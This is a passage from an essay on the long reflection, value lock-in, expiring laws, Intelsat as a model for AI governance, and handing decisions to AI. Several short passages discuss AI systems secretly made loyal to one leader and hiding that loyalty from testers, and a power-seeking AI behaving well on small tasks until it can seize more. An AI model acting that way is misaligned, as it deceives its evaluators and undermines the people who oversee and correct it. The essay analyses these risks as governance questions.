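Stocker doubts that humanity can reach safety before it reflects, as Ord's plan requires, because reaching safety might itself involve irreversible choices. Nuclear weapons are the best understood of the man-made risks, and the danger comes mainly from politics. Eliminating it might take a global government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to create such a power is the kind of decision that people were supposed to make only after reflecting. The same is true of enhancing human intelligence, which MacAskill thought might help people find the right answers. If enhancement also changed what people cared about, they might lose the best future before the reflection began.

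The EA Forum's entry on the long reflection concludes from this criticism that if reducing existential risk always means giving up some moral option value, it may make little sense to divide humanity's future into a safety stage and a later reflection stage.

This is a strong objection to a strict order, but some routes to safety close off far fewer options than others. States can leave a disarmament treaty if it turns out badly, whereas nobody may be able to remove a single government that holds all the weapons. People could give up some safety to keep their choices reversible, and how much would depend on the same comparison of risk and learning as before.

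Stocker also thinks a pause would be unstable. If the first group to explore the galaxy stood to gain enormously, it could be selfishly rational to break the pause, just as it may have been rational for the Allies to build nuclear weapons before the Axis did. The more likely people thought a breach was, the less they would expect to gain from keeping the pause themselves. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could maintain it. This goes a little too far, since people may keep an agreement if others can detect and punish a breach before the violator benefits. But the agreement would have to survive every change of government and technology for as long as the pause lasted.

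The pause would also burden the people who lived through it. Stocker quotes Alexander Herzen, a Russian radical who wrote after the failed revolutions of 1848 that "a goal which is infinitely remote is no goal, only a deception". Hundreds of generations might have to give up new technologies for the sake of people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the Pyramids. They might be more willing if they lived long enough to see the result, but whether to extend human life that far is another question that the reflection was meant to settle.

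A much shorter reflection would avoid most of these problems. Stocker considers using an enormous computer to do the thinking in a few days, but points out that people might still make irreversible mistakes while building it. Goldstein and Salib imagine a superintelligent AI that does the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. If its conclusions were very different from what people believed, society could force everyone to obey them, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue for them in public like anyone else. Goldstein and Salib suspect that public argument might not persuade many people. People might still take generations to accept the results, even if the thinking were this fast.

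### Whether stopping growth would harm judgement

Pausing irreversible change might also require pausing economic growth. Goldstein and Salib calculate that an economy growing at 3 percent a year would be roughly 360 times as large after 200 years. Because growth on that scale changes a society radically, they argue that people could spend 200 years preparing for such changes only if they held them off by blocking even modest growth.

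Ord wouldn't accept this description, since in his version life and progress in most areas continue. But some limits on growth seem hard to avoid if nobody is allowed to settle space. Larks thinks later generations might well interpret the plan as hostile to growth unless somebody objects, and he worries that stagnation would make people worse at thinking.

Larks argues that the physical world corrects people's mistakes. A tribe that loses touch with reality can't hunt, and a company that misunderstands its customers loses money. Engineering trains people to follow chains of reasoning, a habit they can then use in moral philosophy. Without these pressures, he fears, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe or because people punished those who rejected them. He thinks universities, for example, have become less concerned with truth than private businesses have, because academics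 depend so much on their colleagues' opinions and seldom suffer for being wrong. He also mentions Japan's long period of isolation, which, as far as he knows, produced no great advance.

Larks's other argument is about politics. In a growing economy, most people can become better off together. When growth stops, one group can gain only if another loses, so people put their effort into competing for what there is. They would often compete by making moral claims, choosing those that showed they deserved more. A society that was supposed to be discovering moral truth would produce moral propaganda instead.

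The political argument seems the stronger of the two. The quick feedback businesses get is about whether people will buy something, and slaveholders made money for centuries without learning that slavery was wrong. A stagnant society where people quarrel over a fixed supply of goods threatens moral judgement more directly. If stagnation reduced accuracy, the stopping rule would require people to end the wait at once, however safe it was.

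Even a peaceful and prosperous pause might affect what people valued. In a comment under Larks's post, Gloor notes that many people become dedicated altruists out of a kind of desperation about the state of the world. In a world with no urgent moral problems, people would probably form different values. Gloor doesn't say whether those values would be better or worse, but Stocker gives a reason to expect them to be worse in one respect. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, the philosophers of the long reflection might defend whatever theirs depended on. For example, if people had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AI systems to reach that point, the philosophers might be slow to conclude that those systems had mattered.

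### Reflecting without a pause

Defenders of the long reflection can reply that it needs to forbid only changes that are irreversible even in principle. People could still build cities, change their customs and grow richer, although much of this would be very hard to undo, as long as they kept looking for the truth and never made their values impossible to revise. This would need far less policing than the world Hanson describes. But with enough effort, people could reverse almost anything except extinction, so a rule that ignored the difficulty of reversal would forbid hardly anything. A useful rule would have to forbid changes above some level of difficulty, and the lower the level, the more power somebody would need to enforce it.

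Another reply is that critics should compare the reflection with what would happen without it, which might be an AI takeover or a race in which economic pressure shaped everyone's values. This comparison greatly changes how much risk is acceptable. Against the earlier baseline of 44, where someone else might fix values worth 20, waiting is better up to a total risk of about 48 percent. At 1 percent a century, the risk would take some 6,400 years to reach that level. But the comparison helps only if the pause would prevent the bad alternatives, and Hanson worries that the power enforcing it would become one of them.

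A third possibility is to give up the idea of a separate phase. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Beyond Maxipok*, proposes aiming for "good reflective governance", a condition in which the people or institutions in charge reason well enough to correct themselves and to pass power on to successors who reason at least as well. He expects almost all great futures to come about through such a process, because they depend on many decisions that nobody would get right by chance. A civilization that reached this condition would tend to stay in it. Reflection might then continue into the deep future with no deadline, as people took up new questions and perhaps local ones.

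On this view, humanity can reflect without pausing everything else. Larks similarly wants reflection to take place alongside economic growth and the settlement of other galaxies. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, thinks it plausible that humanity should start expanding before the reflection is over, but found almost nothing written on how institutions could work when their members live light years apart.

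Goldstein and Salib raise a problem for this version. If reflection is just what free societies do, liberal countries have been reflecting for centuries, and it is unclear what new process anyone is proposing. Cotton-Barratt makes fairly modest suggestions. He would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, build tools that help with them, and study what good reflective governance would require. He thinks it is too early to commit to a design, partly because a thoughtful dictatorship that had missed something important might be just as stable as a good system. He worries more about leaving out a necessary ingredient than about including unnecessary ones, since a good process can discard what it doesn't need.

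Going ahead with some things while thinking about others gives up part of the option, but may still be worthwhile. Suppose people permanently commit a tenth of their resources to settlement A and leave the rest open, and that value is proportional to resources. A safe wait is then worth 0.1 × 68 + 0.9 × 84 = 82.4, which is 1.6 less than leaving everything open. If spreading out also cut the risk of catastrophe during the wait from 5 percent to about 3 percent, the two plans would be worth about the same. The partial commitment would be much worse if the first settlers could use their tenth to take over the rest.

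## Choosing what to keep open and what to settle

Stopping the first settlers from taking over the rest would require a rule that they couldn't repeal, so people who wanted to leave most things open would still have to lock in at least one. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill argues that people couldn't avoid the paradox by locking in nothing, because cultures would go on competing, and the ideologies that built the strongest armies and tried to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress all the others.

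Supporters of an open future therefore have to choose which institutions to protect, and their choice may favor their own values.

### Whether open institutions are neutral

Besides free speech, MacAskill favors political experiments and "fairly free migration", so that people can leave societies they dislike. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a sympathetic review in a libertarian magazine, concludes that his vision is close to what liberal institutions have promoted for two centuries. In *The freedom of future people*, Schmidt (2023) argues that longtermists should be liberals, particularly if they are uncertain about morality. An article in Prospect defends fixing "meta-values", such as a readiness to reason and empathize, while leaving particular political, sexual and religious views open to challenge.

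People who aren't liberals may not find this neutral. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) objects that wanting a plurality of values is different from accepting that people disagree deeply. Accepting deep disagreement would mean tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious views too, whereas MacAskill hopes that "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values will guide the future. Schliesser also thinks it is very bad for people to have to take part in things their conscience rejects, and expects those who find longtermist aims repugnant to resist them politically.

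Schliesser is right that these institutions don't suit all views equally. A religious community that depends on shielding its children from doubt will probably shrink faster under free speech than a community of keen debaters. But a ban on sceptical speech would favor the believers, so no rule is neutral in its effects. A more modest test is whether a rule takes away anything besides the power to make one's views permanent for everyone else. Under free speech, the believers can keep their faith and try to convert the world, but they can't stop anyone from persuading their grandchildren to leave. Some believers will think the power to prevent this is the only one that matters, and an appeal to neutrality won't persuade them.

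Free migration does worse on this test. A community that excluded newcomers wouldn't make its values permanent for anyone else, so a universal right to move in would restrict communities more than is needed to keep the future open.

Dividing power isn't neutral either, because requiring several bodies to agree before anything changes gives an advantage to people who like things as they are. If the present treatment of hens turns out to be wrong, every delay in changing it would prolong the harm to them.

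MacAskill also raises a doubt about divided power in a note to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the last of his 2025 essays. In the toy model that multiplies five scores, the average future is worth about 0.03 if the scores are independent. The average would be 0.17 under a single decision-maker who did equally well or badly on all five, because that person would occasionally get everything right. He finds this intriguing but says the terrible record of centralized power calls for caution.

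A fairly small handicap would cancel the advantage. If a sole ruler could never score above about 0.72, the average would fall back to 0.03. MacAskill gives reasons to expect such a handicap in an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026. He says that people who gain total power are not a random sample, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao show, and that absolute rulers rarely face the disagreement from equals that makes people reconsider their values.

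Rules for revision bring the paradox back, because people must decide whether those rules can also be revised. Free speech is weakly protected if a simple majority can abolish it, and locked in if nobody ever can. A compulsory delay is one way to protect it without making it permanent. If abolition required three generations in a row to agree, and each independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting it, any given three would have a one in a thousand chance of agreeing. The same rule would delay good amendments for just as long, and it would not stop a ruler who ignored it.

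MacAskill compares his aim to the US Constitutional Convention, which he thinks fixed a way of deliberating that left room for experiment. But a deliberative constitution can also entrench a terrible wrong. The convention barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and shielded that clause from amendment until the same year.

### Ways to buy time

*How to Make the Future Better* proposes several ways to delay decisions that might commit civilization to one path. MacAskill warns that he hasn't examined the proposals deeply and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

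One proposal is to prevent rulers from using AI to make themselves irreplaceable. MacAskill draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group might do this. Developers could make AI systems loyal to a single leader, perhaps hiding that loyalty from testers, or give a few people sole access to the systems best at strategy and weapons design. MacAskill would require AI systems to refuse to help with coups, restrict what even senior executives can do with a company's models, and have armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. These rules would preserve the option of removing a government, mainly for the citizens living under it.

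Efforts to stop today's autocracies from dominating the world could make the plan fail. Democracies might hurry their own AI development, which could feed an arms race and leave one of them dominant. MacAskill thinks even a democracy could well turn autocratic once it no longer needs its people as workers or soldiers, so he prefers a coalition. If each of five members had an independent 20 percent chance of turning autocratic, the chance that a majority would do so would be only about 6 percent. But if AI replaced workers and soldiers in all five countries at once, the chances would not be independent, and the risk of a majority turning autocratic would be higher.

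Another proposal is to delay claims on space. The sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. Nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system. Restrictions on taking them would preserve the chance for everyone who wouldn't get there first, and for people not yet born, to help decide how to share them. Longtermists would also lose very little by waiting, since so few galaxies go out of reach each year.

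The main obstacle is that governments consider rapid space settlement too remote to discuss. A 2015 US law already lets citizens and companies own what they extract from asteroids. MacAskill thinks the world probably won't delay, and that whoever seizes the resources first may well keep them. He suggests small additions to new space treaties, such as Ord's proposed clause making travel beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. Other rules might take effect only when the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

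People could also settle who owns space and leave open what to do with it. In the 2018 interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill imagined giving each of ten billion living people perhaps a thousand galaxies and letting them trade. He thought the outcome would be pretty good, but he worried that if there is a correct answer about what is valuable, many owners might miss it. Later generations would get only what the owners chose to pass on.

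MacAskill's most ambitious proposal is to slow down an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. This would delay many decisions at once and give existing institutions time to react. He thinks most leaders, including those of the United States and China, would want a slower pace, because an economy that doubled every six months might remove them from power. Their self-interest makes a slowdown more likely, but the delay would protect the options of present rulers before anyone else's.

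A slowdown could fail if one country secretly went faster to try to overtake the others. Governments can count power stations and chip factories, but would find it much harder to police software improvements. MacAskill suggests that one country or coalition might get so far ahead that it could slow down without losing its lead. It would then hold much of the power that his measures against autocracy are meant to divide. He recognizes this conflict and prefers a leading group whose members can check one another.

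### Laws that expire

MacAskill also proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. This would let whoever holds power then change course. He recommends it especially for questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as the rights of AI systems and the ownership of space.

Jefferson made the same proposal for all laws in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter dated September 6, 1789. He held that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning they may use it but may not burden it with obligations that outlast them. To find how long a law could bind people, he used the French naturalist Buffon's table of deaths and imagined a society in which 23,994 people were born each year and died at the ages in the table. The society would always have 348,417 people over the age of 21. Half of them would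 be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and after that most of the adults who had made a law would be dead. Jefferson rounded the figure up and concluded that every law naturally expires after 19 years.

He expected the reply that a new generation can always repeal an old law. He answered that repeal would be as good as automatic expiry only if majorities could always get their way, and that in practice factions, bribery and unequal representation stop them. A determined minority can block the repeal of a law that has no expiry date, but it can also block the renewal of one that does.

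Expiry is therefore a good rule for laws that grant power but not for laws that limit it. If a parliament gives the police emergency control over every AI system, that law should lapse automatically, because the people who benefit from it will resist repeal. A guarantee of free elections should not lapse, since a would-be dictator could end it by blocking a single renewal vote. A ban on claiming other stars also limits power. If it expired while negotiators were still arguing, whoever had the fastest ships could take everything. A temporary agreement about space should therefore specify what happens if nobody agrees on its successor, and it would be safer for the ban to continue by default.

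Jefferson's argument is about consent, so it would apply even to a perfect law. Someone who wants values left open in order to find better ones has no reason to copy his 19-year term, and should instead base the term on how quickly people are learning. MacAskill points out that Jefferson's reasoning would not apply to a generation that never died, although he suspects that over long enough periods we should treat a person's later selves as different people. He also suggests that some terms might run until AI systems had done a certain amount of computing, because they could do an enormous amount of thinking in 20 years.

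Madison replied that the doctrine was "not in all respects compatible with the course of human affairs" (reproduced in *Jefferson* 1999). One of his arguments, as the law professor Ilan Wurman explains in the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, was that the living are indebted to the dead for improvements they benefit from, such as a constitution. This debt is a reason to honor a treaty that earlier people made sacrifices to secure, but a weaker reason to keep a settlement of values, because later generations may deny that it was an improvement.

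### Intelsat's temporary agreement

MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, describe how the United States and its allies began with interim agreements. These started with 11 countries, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*. The United States held 60.1 percent of the votes at first, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent, though important decisions also needed some allied votes. To get these favorable terms quickly, it promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The interim agreement set a deadline of January 1, 1969 for a report on the permanent terms, according to a paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*.

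| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 20, 1964 | The interim arrangement began |
| 1965 | Intelsat launched its first satellite |
| December 1968 | Its governing committee delivered the report |
| February 1969 | The first conference on permanent terms opened |
| 1969 | The network reached every continent |
| May 1971 | Negotiators agreed on a text |
| February 12, 1973 | The permanent agreements took effect, with the US vote capped at 40 percent |

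The temporary arrangement lasted eight and a half years. The deadline got the members to start talks but not to finish them, and by the time they agreed, the network had been running for years. The interim agreements also required the permanent terms to protect members' investments and keep to the original principles, including a single global system. The members eventually kept the language of a single system but added a procedure for setting up separate ones.

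Forethought has suggested similar arrangements for AI. In one note, it recommends that a coalition of democracies develop AGI under explicitly interim rules. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, it prefers Intelsat as a model and tries to avoid locking in major decisions. But an AI project could make far more irreversible choices in eight years than a satellite network could.

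Intelsat's other members also still had bargaining power in 1969, because a global network needed ground stations in their countries. A country that gained superintelligence during the interim period might no longer need its partners. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, and MacAskill expects this to give them substantial influence early in an intelligence explosion. If that influence is likely to fade, the renewal should come while they still have it.

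### Renewal by people with other values

The United States expected to lose influence when the agreement came up for renewal, and accepted this in advance. It will often be harder to foresee who will hold power and what they will want. In the worked example, adopting settlement A for one term and then leaving the choice to later decision-makers has the same long-run value as waiting, so it requires the same 75 percent chance that they share our aim.

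Repeated renewals add to the danger. If each renewal carries a 1 percent chance that the people in power use it to make their own values permanent, the chance that this happens within a thousand years is about 41 percent with 19-year terms and about 10 percent with 100-year terms. But with the longer terms, a bad law could last about five times as long before anyone had to defend it. MacAskill adds that rivals might spend huge resources competing for influence whenever a renewal was due.

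Staggering the renewal dates would reduce both problems. The US Senate puts only about a third of its seats up for election at a time, so voters who are angry one year can't replace the whole chamber. If the rules on space, AI rights and voting came up for renewal in different decades, a faction would have to stay in power much longer to rewrite them all.

### When steering beats waiting

In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill writes that if lock-in is unavoidable, people should promote open-minded values over narrow ones. He thinks removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be even better, partly because nobody would then need to race to lock in their own values first.

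Whether prevention or steering does more good depends on how likely lock-in is. Suppose the future is worth 84 if the question stays open and 20 if somebody locks in bad values. A campaign can either prevent lock-in, reducing its chance by ten percentage points, or steer it, improving the values so that a locked-in future is worth 30. Prevention gains 6.4. Steering gains 10 multiplied by the chance of lock-in, so it is better only if that chance is above 64 percent. If steering could raise the value of a locked-in future to 40, it would be better above 32 percent.

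Steering seems to require the knowledge that people were waiting to acquire, but people may know how to improve a process without knowing what conclusions it should reach. MacAskill's example is training AI systems to be morally uncertain and to want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. A system with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning might correct itself, while one with slightly wrong values would probably protect those values. He doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want products that make predictable moral judgements and avoid controversy.

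Voting methods are a more ordinary example. Most democracies let voters name only one candidate, although researchers have long known of better methods, such as letting people approve as many candidates as they like. Existing institutions rarely change their method, because doing so would change who holds power. The founders of a new international body could choose a better method at the start, and the choice might last as long as the body did.

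Steering also raises the question of who steers. Schliesser complains that MacAskill, in writing "we", presumes to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. MacAskill shares some of this worry, and says that people who seek power to do good should doubt their motives and whether they would keep their ideals. He prefers methods that tend to work only for people who are right, such as arguing in public. This preference is sensible, but a lock-in only a few years away may leave little time for public argument.

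### Viatopia

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) gives his fullest account of viatopia, the halfway state he wants society to aim for. He compares it to the high ground that lost hikers climb for a view before they know where they should be heading. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at one ideal society, and with futurist Kevin Kelly's protopianism, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks that generations of confident utopians have been wrong in ways their descendants found obvious, and that protopianism gives no guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

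He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. A society's primary goods might include wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time. It would not need to last long, because superintelligent systems could reflect quickly.

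A footnote defines viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Openness isn't part of this definition. If the right settlement in the worked example is the best feasible outcome, then a society that fixes A today, which is worth 68, already counts as a viatopia. In the version with five questions, fixing today's best guesses is worth only 14.5, and a society qualifies only if its decision-makers' accuracy reaches about 0.84 on each question. So whether a viatopia has to stay open depends on how fragile value is.

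David Mathers, a commenter on the essay, asks why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. One answer, drawn from the hikers analogy, is that high ground is useful for nearly every destination. This holds up well for a low risk of catastrophe but less well for technology, which would also help a civilization that went wrong do far more harm. Mathers also noticed that any discussion of concentrated power or wealth is missing from the essay. A month later, in the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill treated how widely to distribute power as one of the central questions about viatopia.

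Another commenter, Simon, suggested that well-regulated markets might be the best route, arguing that economists have proved that markets without failures maximize social welfare. Ord replied that the theorem shows only that nobody could gain without someone else losing, which could be true even if one person had everything and eight billion lived in misery. Simon agreed that redistribution would also be needed.

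Wei Dai's objection is the most serious, because it concerns the process meant to correct all other mistakes. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society can't simply arrange for the better ones to win. Dai also thinks that AI may worsen people's weakness at philosophy. On this view, viatopia would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everyone to accept. Such a breakthrough is more than is needed just to improve on a settlement made today, but a near-best future might well require it.

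Tristan Katz objected that a positive vision of life after superintelligence might make people too eager for a transition they should be trying to delay. Viatopia need not have this effect, since people might delay superintelligence in order to reach viatopia first. But the essay treats the transition as already under way.

### Handing decisions to AI

In 2018 MacAskill called it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and do it. The worked example shows why the idea is tempting. In it, people with AI advisers have an accuracy of 0.85 and a 90 percent chance of sharing our aim, and leaving the choice to them is worth 81.2. An AI with an accuracy of 0.95 would do better if it had more than about an 81 percent chance of sharing our aim. The plan isn't absurd, but its success depends on a probability nobody knows how to measure, and people who turned out to be wrong might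 get no second chance.

Under the gradual handover he suggested instead, people could start by handing over decisions they can check and reverse. But a system's good behavior on small questions may reveal little about how it would behave on large ones, since a system seeking power would have good reason to behave well until it had enough.

MacAskill's emphasis has since shifted. In *How to Make the Future Better* he worries that humanity will give helpful and morally aligned AI systems too little influence over its most important decisions. Officials might distrust good advice or adopt it slowly, and so make serious moral errors that AI advisers could have helped them avoid. This doesn't contradict his earlier warning, because a government can ignore advice. But he also told Wiblin that he expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI systems as they come to trust them, and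 that a handful of companies currently determine how those systems use their discretion.

He would give the systems a character somewhere between a tool that does whatever its user wants and an agent with goals entirely its own. The systems would encourage people to reflect and to consider others, without promoting a particular moral view. Wiblin pointed out that some people would find even this much guidance disturbing, especially if the company that designed the system had values unlike theirs.

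A gradual handover could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If a health ministry let an AI system set its priorities for forty years, it might still have the legal right to overrule the system but no officials left who knew how to do the job.
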